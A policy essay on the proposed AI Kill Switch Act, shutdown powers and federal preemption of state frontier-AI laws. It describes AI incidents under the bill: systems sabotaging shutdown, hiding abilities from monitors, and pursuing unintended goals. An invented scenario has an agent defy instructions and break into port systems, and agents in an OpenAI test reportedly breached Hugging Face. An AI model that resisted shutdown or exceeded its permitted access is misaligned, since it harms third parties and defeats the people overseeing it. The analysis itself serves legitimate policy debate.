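Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's bill covers both the shutdown switch and the power to order its use. They introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, but the draft on Lieu's website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed any intrusion. The sponsors had therefore written the bill before the breach gave them a reason for urgency, although Reason reported concerns that it was a knee-jerk reaction to one incident.

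The draft's thresholds, reporting deadline and fines match those that Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives for the bill as introduced. The draft covers a company that offers an AI system to others through a hosted service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Developing the system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices. A company that provides a system only for personal, academic or noncommercial use is exempt.

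These limits leave out start-ups and most of the doctors Paul worried about. But the definition includes companies that run products built on a frontier model, so a medical software firm that earned $500 million from such a product might need a kill switch. The Homeland Security secretary would update the definitions every year by regulation. The FRONTIER Act lets officials only raise its thresholds, whereas Lieu and Moran would let them raise or lower theirs.

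A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from running, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down entirely. It would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of the following outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
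- It hides an ability, intention or action from whatever monitors it or can shut it down.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Once such an incident occurred, the secretary could order the company to act, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The secretary would work through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that defends civilian networks.

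The sponsors describe a graduated response. The draft's mildest step is slowing the system or limiting its users or computing power, followed by disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, and shutting it down. A company could also move work that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. But the secretary would only have to consider this graduated response when writing the rules. The binding limit is that an emergency order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

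The department could impose fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the bill's rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, but only after notice and a chance for a hearing. It could also ask the attorney general to go to court.

### An invented incident

Suppose a company earned $2 billion last year from an AI agent that took $300 million of computing to train. A freight firm uses the agent to schedule deliveries and tells it to stay out of other companies' systems. The agent breaks into the booking systems of three ports anyway and moves its customer's containers to the front of the line. Other companies' food spoils, at a cost of $30 million, and nobody is hurt. The bill would work roughly as follows:

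1. On 1 March 2027 the company discovers the intrusions. The bill requires it to have a switch but does not require it to use one without an order. The company suspends the freight firm's account on its own initiative.
2. The company has to decide whether this is a covered incident. The damage is well below $100 million. The company could argue that punctual delivery was the goal everyone intended and that only the method was wrong. But the definition of lost control specifically includes disobeying instructions where critical infrastructure is concerned, and ports are critical infrastructure, so it probably applies.
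3. The company's report is due on 16 March, but it reports on 3 March.
4. On 4 March, after the required consultations, the secretary orders the company to suspend the agent for every customer. The company must do so, preserve the model's weights and logs, warn its customers and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks.
5. The company thinks that suspending one account was enough. It has until 6 March to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary has not answered by 11 March, the answer is no.
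6. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington until 3 May. The bill sets no deadline for the judges. The company could ask them to suspend the order while they consider it, as companies often do with agency orders.

By 11 March the company would have lost about $38 million in revenue, more than the damage at the ports. The order might still have been right, because nobody could know how many other customers' agents were about to do the same thing. But even if the company fixed the fault on 20 March, it would have no clear way to get the order lifted. The 48 hours for asking the secretary to reconsider would be over, and the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no standard for ending one.

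The example also shows that 15 days is a long time to wait for a report in an emergency. The department could act sooner if the ports called it, but a secretary who learned of an incident only from the company might issue an order two weeks late. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting loss of control makes more sense.

The fines work better on this company than on the largest ones. It earns about $5.5 million a day from the agent, so obeying a shutdown order would cost it much less than a $20 million fine. OpenAI takes in about $110 million a day, based on the revenue reported in August. If a shutdown order covered most of its products, paying the fine would be cheaper than complying, and the government would have to rely on a court order.

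### Two incidents the bill might miss

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, states that the bill addresses problems caused by the Hugging Face breach and by Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The draft bill might not apply to either case.

The Hugging Face breach began in a test of models that OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others. A government lawyer could argue that the exclusion protects testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. That might persuade a judge, but an unreleased model still would not have earned $500 million from customers. Congress could remove the doubt by covering any model that reaches computers outside its developer's control.

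Anthropic's case is less ambiguous because the bill requires the Homeland Security secretary to find that an incident has occurred, and the government's public complaint about Fable 5 concerned what someone might do after getting around its safeguards. Under the bill as drafted, the secretary would have had no basis for an order in June unless officials knew of an incident they have not disclosed.

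### The June order

The government has so far taken a frontier model away from the American public once, using export controls, which were meant for another purpose. On 12 June the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under export controls, giving restricted technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. The controls can therefore separate people by nationality, but they are poorly suited to a model that is dangerous in anyone's hands.

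According to *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026), officials had concluded that the models' guardrails were not good enough to prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents. If that was the reason, an order covering only foreign users did not fit it, because an American who got past the guardrails could do as much damage. The models went offline for everyone because Anthropic could not tell in real time which users were foreign, not because the department ordered a shutdown. Anthropic disputed that the flaw in Fable 5 was dangerous.

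Anthropic also had little prospect of a quick court ruling. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the general law that companies use to challenge federal agencies, which leaves mainly constitutional claims. The controls interrupted access to the models for 19 days, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the models as "temporarily blocked."

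Adam Thierer, Neil Chilson and Dean Ball all condemned the order. They could object without believing the model was safe, because an official could use the same power to cut off a harmless one.

### The case for a defined power

The June order provides the best conservative argument for giving government a shutdown power by statute. Lieu writes that Washington had no defined risk thresholds and no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown, and that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". His point fits Hayek's preference for rules announced in advance. Moran, the conservative of the two sponsors, appeals to stewardship, by which he means that people should keep the ability to control what they build.

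The bill would give companies protections that Anthropic did not have in June. The secretary would have to identify an incident, choose a proportionate response and report to Congress on both. A company could appeal to the secretary and then to a court.

But a defined shutdown power restrains officials only if it replaces the improvised one. The draft bill would add a new power without stopping the Commerce Department from using export controls against an AI model, so a future administration could use whichever law had fewer safeguards. Conservatives who are willing to accept the bargain should insist that the new procedure be the only way to shut down a commercial model in peacetime, with genuine exports treated separately.

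Lieu also argues that government already removes dangerous products from the market, citing contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars. These examples support the principle, but the agencies he mentions face limits that his bill lacks. The Food and Drug Administration must give a company the chance to recall food voluntarily before ordering a recall, and it must offer a hearing within two days of the order. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has to go to court to get an imminently hazardous toy off the shelves. Another of his examples, a stolen iPhone that its owner can erase remotely, supports Kennedy's design better than his own because the owner controls the erasure.

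He cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters, including majorities in both parties, supported requiring companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. As he describes it, the question was about the companies' ability, so the poll does not show that those voters want a cabinet secretary to order shutdowns.

Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network and a supporter of the bill, says in the sponsors' announcement that developers who can shut down their agents will release them faster and win customers from those who cannot. If he is right, companies already have a commercial reason to build the switch, which weakens the case for the bill. The best reason for a law would then be the harm to people who are not customers.

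### The internet kill switch of 2010

Congress had a similar argument in 2010. Joe Lieberman, a Connecticut independent, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, proposed letting the president declare a national cyber emergency and have the Department of Homeland Security impose emergency measures on the companies that run critical networks. Opponents called it an internet kill switch. According to Reason, its backers abandoned the proposal partly because concentrating control over the internet in government could threaten speech and create a single point of failure.

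The sponsors made an argument similar to Lieu's. A 1934 law already let the president close or take over communications facilities in wartime, and they thought a precise modern power would be safer than a vague old one. Emergency measures under their bill would have lapsed after 30 days unless the president renewed them, and an amended version required Congress's approval after 120 days. The public debate paid little attention to these limits. In January 2011 Egypt's government cut off the internet during mass protests, and comparisons with that shutdown badly hurt the American proposal. The sponsors reintroduced it with a clause forbidding the government to shut down the internet, but it did not pass.

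Shutting down one company's AI model would threaten public debate much less than closing the internet, because rival models and every website and newspaper would keep running. The threat would grow if most people got their information through one or two AI systems.

### The case against

Thierer mainly objects that officials are unlikely to use such a power well. He told Reason that the government probably could not stop an intrusion quickly with a bill like this, and that the power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". The breach at Hugging Face supports his first point. By the time OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents, it had as much reason as the government to stop them, and it later paused parts of its work without an order.

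The second half depends on who holds the power. The secretary, the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence all serve the same president, so consultation among them is a weak check. Trump's officials have already punished Anthropic in a dispute over military use of its models, and in November Trump pressed Nvidia's directors to take Jensen Huang back as chief executive after he resigned. Conservatives who trust Trump should consider how a Democratic successor might use the power. RedState reports that Barack Obama privately told Democrats he would center his agenda on AI if he were running again.

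CISA is a particularly awkward choice for conservatives because many Republicans distrust it for working with social media companies on what it considered election misinformation. In 2023 a federal appeals court found that the agency had probably violated the First Amendment, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing. Paul said that year that he would like to eliminate the agency.

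The draft's provision on suspending accounts would probably alarm him more than the shutdown power. It would require a company to be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that the company or the secretary identified as posing a risk of an incident or of a violation of the law or the company's terms of service. An emergency order could include such a suspension. The order would have to be proportionate to an incident, which limits this power a good deal, but terms of service can forbid offensive or misleading content, and a secretary should not enforce those rules. Deleting the reference to terms of service would solve the problem without weakening the response to a rogue agent.

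Some critics think the switch itself could be dangerous. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) calls the idea science fiction that makes for bad policy. A more sober worry is that hospitals and power companies may come to depend on an AI system, so that a mistaken order, or a hacker who got hold of the switch, could stop them all at once. The bill partly addresses this. It leaves each company in charge of its own switch, so there would be no master control in Washington for hackers to seize. It also requires the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, though it does not repeat that requirement for emergency orders.

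The bill would also do little about foreign or open-weight models. The government could act against a foreign company that sells a hosted service to Americans, but not against one that serves only customers elsewhere. A developer that only publishes its model's weights would probably not be covered, because the definition requires a hosted service or something like it. This spares open-weight developers a duty they could not perform, but the secretary would have to consider how companies distribute weights when updating the definitions, and could decide to cover these developers. A company that both publishes and hosts its model could switch off only its own service. Lieu based his argument for urgency on closed-weight models, saying the advanced ones were already carrying out unauthorized hacks (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

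Closed models are currently the most capable and are the ones that have carried out the break-ins, so a shutdown power limited to them would still cover most of the immediate danger. It will cover less if open models reach the same abilities, and a user who wanted to avoid American controls could then download one.

### Triggers, time limits and review

The designs differ most in what can set off an order, how long it lasts and who can overturn it.

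| | AI Kill Switch Act | June 2026 order | 2010 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland Security secretary, after consulting two other officials | Commerce Department | President |
| Trigger | A finding that a covered incident has occurred | No published criteria | A declared national cyber emergency |
| Time limit | None | None published; access returned after 19 days | 30 days, renewable; Congress's approval needed after 120 |
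| Review | Reconsideration by the secretary, then a federal appeals court | Little beyond private negotiation and constitutional claims | Congress, once the limit was reached |

A good trigger is specific enough for a company to know when it applies. The bill's figures for deaths and damage meet that standard. Its definition of loss of control is much vaguer, because it sets no minimum level of harm and AI systems often do something slightly different from what people intended. The obvious fix is to require serious danger to people outside the company. The requirement that an incident has already occurred is too strict for the worst cases. If a model could reliably help someone make a pathogen, a government that waited for the first outbreak would act too late. The FRONTIER Act covers such cases by letting the commerce secretary issue an emergency order when a company's assessor finds an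 imminent catastrophic risk.

A time limit on a shutdown order does little if the official who gave the order can also renew it. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in November 1979 every year since. A limit works better when someone else must approve extensions. Congress is too slow to do this for a shutdown that might last days or weeks, so the job would fall to the courts.

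Federal surveillance law offers a workable pattern. In an emergency, the attorney general can begin watching a suspected foreign agent without a court order but must apply to a judge within seven days. An AI law could similarly let the secretary act at once and make the order lapse after a week unless a judge extended it. The government would then have to justify keeping a model offline, whereas the House bill leaves the company to sue. Juan Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute wants officials to defend any shutdown before a judge. Anthropic, which might face such orders, has drafted a bill that would have a judge decide whether to halt a model.

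The decision would still be hard, because a judge hearing a dispute like the one in June would have less technical knowledge than either side. But both sides would have to put their evidence on record, and the judge could hear from an outside evaluator before deciding.

Lieu wants his bill passed before this Congress ends on 3 January. In late November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee. If it lapses, he will be well placed to reintroduce it, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November.

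## Whether states or Washington should act

Congress has passed none of these bills, but California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier-safety laws. Conservatives who dislike those laws can fight them state by state or ask Congress to override them, which is called preemption. They disagree about which to do because each option follows from a principle most of them hold.

### One market and fifty legislatures

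The first principle is a single national market. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states partly because the early states had obstructed one another's trade. A chatbot is the same product in Ohio and Oregon, and small companies may not be able to afford the lawyers they would need to comply with fifty sets of state laws.

The second is federalism, under which states govern themselves unless there is a good reason for Washington to step in. Milton Friedman preferred county government to state government and state government to Washington, because people can move away from local rules they dislike. Defenders of federalism also call the states laboratories, an image from a 1932 dissent in which Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". The experiment in that case was an Oklahoma law requiring a license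 to make ice, and an established ice company was using the law to shut down a newcomer.

Neither Friedman's argument nor Brandeis's fits frontier AI well. A developer cannot escape California's rules by moving to Texas if it still wants to sell to Californians. One state's policy can also put the rest of the country at risk, because an agent trained in a state with no safety rules can break into computers anywhere. A state that delays a model may delay it for everyone. These effects are a reason for Washington to act, but Americans could not escape a bad federal rule by moving to another state, or compare it with another state's results.

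### From the moratorium to the White House framework

In 2025 congressional Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their budget bill, with no federal safety rules to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans among the opponents. Populists such as Steve Bannon had also campaigned against it.

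The Senate was less opposed to preemption than the vote suggests. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Ted Cruz, then abandoned it because she thought it left children unprotected. After the deal collapsed, Cruz himself voted to strike the moratorium. The episode shows that senators would not override the states without offering anything in return, but many of the 99 might still accept a federal standard.

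Donald Trump then declared in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", in a statement quoted in Jung (2026), *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from federal broadband money meant for purposes other than building networks.

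A president cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has made that argument against each of the administration's moves, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC wants far more regulation than most conservatives do, but a conservative who takes federalism seriously should agree with Butler here. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting state AI laws. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

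A 2023 Supreme Court ruling also makes the task force's job harder. The opinion, by the conservative justice Neil Gorsuch, let California ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in cramped pens, although farmers in other states would bear most of the cost. After that ruling, courts are unlikely to strike down a state AI law merely because it affects companies nationwide.

Lawsuits can help change a state law even without a ruling. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024. In May 2026, before either case was decided, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices to the public. EPIC complained that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

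On 20 March 2026 a White House framework asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that it urges Congress to let states keep applying their general child-protection laws to AI, which answers part of Blackburn's complaint. But AP did not list frontier safety among the framework's aims, so on those terms Congress would have overridden the state frontier laws without replacing them.

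### Utah's HB 286

In Utah, the White House opposed a member of its own party. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked in sales at Google and the software company Workday, wrote HB 286, the AI Transparency Act. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes its terms. The bill covered developers of models above 10^26 operations, the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and placed its heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. It would have required four main things:

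- Large developers would publish a safety plan.
- They would also publish a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach.
- Companies would report safety incidents to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days.
- Whistleblowers would gain a right to sue.

A House committee approved the bill without a dissenting vote. On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the state Senate. Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it, perhaps once it had no prospect of passing.

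By calling the state's rule "unfixable", the White House ruled out negotiating over its details, which were mild. Five months later Jay Obernolte proposed a stricter version for the whole country in the FRONTIER Act. The White House must therefore have objected mainly to a state writing such a rule, or to anyone writing one.

Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, took Fiefia's side. In Blaze Media's *The next fight over freedom will run through AI models* (2026), he agrees that Washington should stop Democratic states from pushing ideology into AI models, but argues that a duty to disclose serious risks does not do that. He would use Republican states as testing grounds. He also argues that American companies already face the European Union's AI Act, so without American rules the EU will set the standard. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the market would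 be unregulated without Utah's law. But companies that sell in Europe would have to obey the European rules either way, so HB 286 would have added to their duties.

On 23 June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent, and he is now senator-elect. State primaries depend on many things, so the result does not prove that Utah Republicans wanted his AI bill, but it does show that a Republican could defy the White House on AI and still win in a very Republican state.

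A week before the primary, Fiefia had joined 202 other state lawmakers in a letter to Congress opposing the June draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counts 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, so almost as many Republicans as Democrats signed the letter against preemption.

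### Section 9(b)

The FRONTIER Act replaced the three-year freeze with a narrower clause. Section 9(b), printed in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would bar states and cities from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies. Trahan's office says this narrowing won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft.

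The clause covers a narrower subject than the June freeze but has no end date, so Fiefia's complaint that "three years is a lifetime in AI" applies even more strongly to it, at least on catastrophic risk.

It also leaves a gap. The federal duties start at 10^26 operations, but the clause shields any company that builds or owns an AI model. Federal law would not require a developer just below the threshold to disclose anything to the public about catastrophic risk, and states could not require it either. The gap would widen if officials raised the threshold.

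The bill would also give large developers a year to publish their safety plans without delaying preemption, so California could lose its power to enforce its disclosure law months before the federal one took effect. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute praised the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

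The word "new" is also ambiguous, since it could mean duties that states create after the act passes or any duty beyond the federal ones. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, so the sponsors meant to reach laws that states had already passed. A judge who relied only on the text might not apply the act to those laws.

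The clause might also leave states their most drastic option, a shutdown order, because none of the three areas mentions switching a model off. The act's own emergency powers are exclusive, but only against other federal officials who claim an imminent catastrophe. That would protect companies from another improvised federal order on those grounds, but a state could still try to pass its own shutdown law. It would be odd for Congress to bar Utah from asking a company for a safety report while leaving it room to order a shutdown.

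In return, state attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office (2026) called the same arrangement in the June draft "cooperative federalism" and said it would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". Republicans may now like this less because Democrats won the attorney general's office in five more states in November, including Texas and Ohio, according to Lau and colleagues.

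### From a ceiling to a floor

Section 9(b) as introduced works like a ceiling in the areas it covers, because states may not go beyond the federal rules. Lori Trahan's outline of 19 November would turn it into a floor, so federal law would override weaker state laws and let stricter ones stand. HB 286 is a rough example of what would change.

| Duty in HB 286 | Section 9(b) as introduced | Floor preemption |
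|---|---|---|
| Public safety plan | Barred | Stands if it protects the public more than the federal plan |
| Incident report within 15 days | Barred | Probably gives way to the 72-hour federal deadline |
| Child protection plan | Stands | Stands |
| Whistleblowers' right to sue | Probably stands | Stands |

Someone would have to decide which law protects people more, and that is not always obvious. Utah's deadline is later than the federal one, but the state report would go to a state office that would not automatically receive the federal report. A court could reasonably see Utah's law as weaker protection or as additional protection.

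The Clean Air Act, which Trahan's office cites as a model, lets states set stricter limits on factories, which stay in one place. It generally bars them from setting their own standards for new cars, which manufacturers sell nationwide, although California can ask for a waiver. An AI model resembles the car, and a hospital's use of it resembles the factory. By that analogy, the July bill divided authority about right, since it set uniform rules for developers and left rules for users to the states.

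The change also weakens the bill's appeal to the Republicans it needs. Obernolte presented uniformity as one of the bill's main benefits, and he has not signed on to the rewrite. A conservative who accepted federal audits in exchange for uniform rules would now get only the audits. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favors light regulation, argued in June that preemption would require compromise between the parties. The House Democrats who will control the next draft have less need to compromise, except to get past a veto.

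### What a patchwork costs

The best-known estimate of the cost of state AI laws comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, calculated that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

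Federal taxes take roughly 17 percent of national output, so $561 billion in revenue implies about $3.3 trillion of additional output over the decade, somewhat less than 1 percent of what the economy will produce. An effect of that size is possible, but nobody has observed it. The calculation assumes that state laws noticeably slow AI adoption, that adoption raises productivity, and that preemption would remove the delay. If state laws had half the effect on output that Wagener assumes, about $280 billion of the savings would disappear.

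The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, but few deal with frontier safety. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that frontier measures in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts share core priorities and emphasize published safety frameworks. Their details differ, but disclosure duties are easier to combine than rules about how to build a product. California gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident and New York gives them 72 hours, so a company that meets New York's deadline meets both.

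The patchwork of state laws is a real problem in other areas. At a panel on 1 December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can keep. He warned that such rules hurt small businesses most and could drive some services out of a state. But the FRONTIER Act expressly leaves age verification to the states, so even the July version would not have solved the problem in his best example.

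On the same panel, Fiefia replied to Schruers that states had acted because Congress had not. He would let Washington handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. HB 286 regulated catastrophic risk, so he was in effect calling his bill a substitute for a federal law. He and Obernolte disagree less than their positions on preemption suggest.

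### No rule or one rule

People who oppose state AI laws do not all trust the market. The Daily Economy article proposes blocking state AI laws without giving federal agencies new powers, whereas Adam Thierer would replace state frontier rules with federal oversight. Schruers said the real question was whether the country would have "a harmonized national approach". A conservative who wants no new rules must rely on customers, investors and courts. Someone who wants one federal rule may doubt the market, or may expect regulation and prefer a single rule to many state ones.

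When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it barred states from regulating fares, routes and services so that they could not undo the reform, but it left air safety to the Federal Aviation Administration. Conservatives who want no AI rule at any level can reasonably cite this as a precedent for preempting states on prices and entry. It offers less support for preempting them on safety with no federal rule in their place.

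State law also makes it harder to tell how AI companies would behave without regulation. California's disclosure law has applied to frontier developers since January 2026, so the companies that paused training that year were not in an unregulated market. The law did not order them to pause, but it required them to report serious incidents to the state. A moratorium on state AI laws without a federal replacement would have been a better test of market self-correction, but it would have put the public at risk.

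Industry has mostly stopped asking for that test. CCIA now argues for one standard, though it was not among the nine organizations Trahan's office quoted in July praising the FRONTIER Act. Democrats' gains in the November elections make separate state laws less attractive to companies, because the party will hold 30 governorships and has taken full control of six more states. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected Congress to enact a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Schruers doubted that any legislation would be comprehensive. Fiefia will bring his bill back in Utah's next session, when he will be a member of the chamber where it failed.
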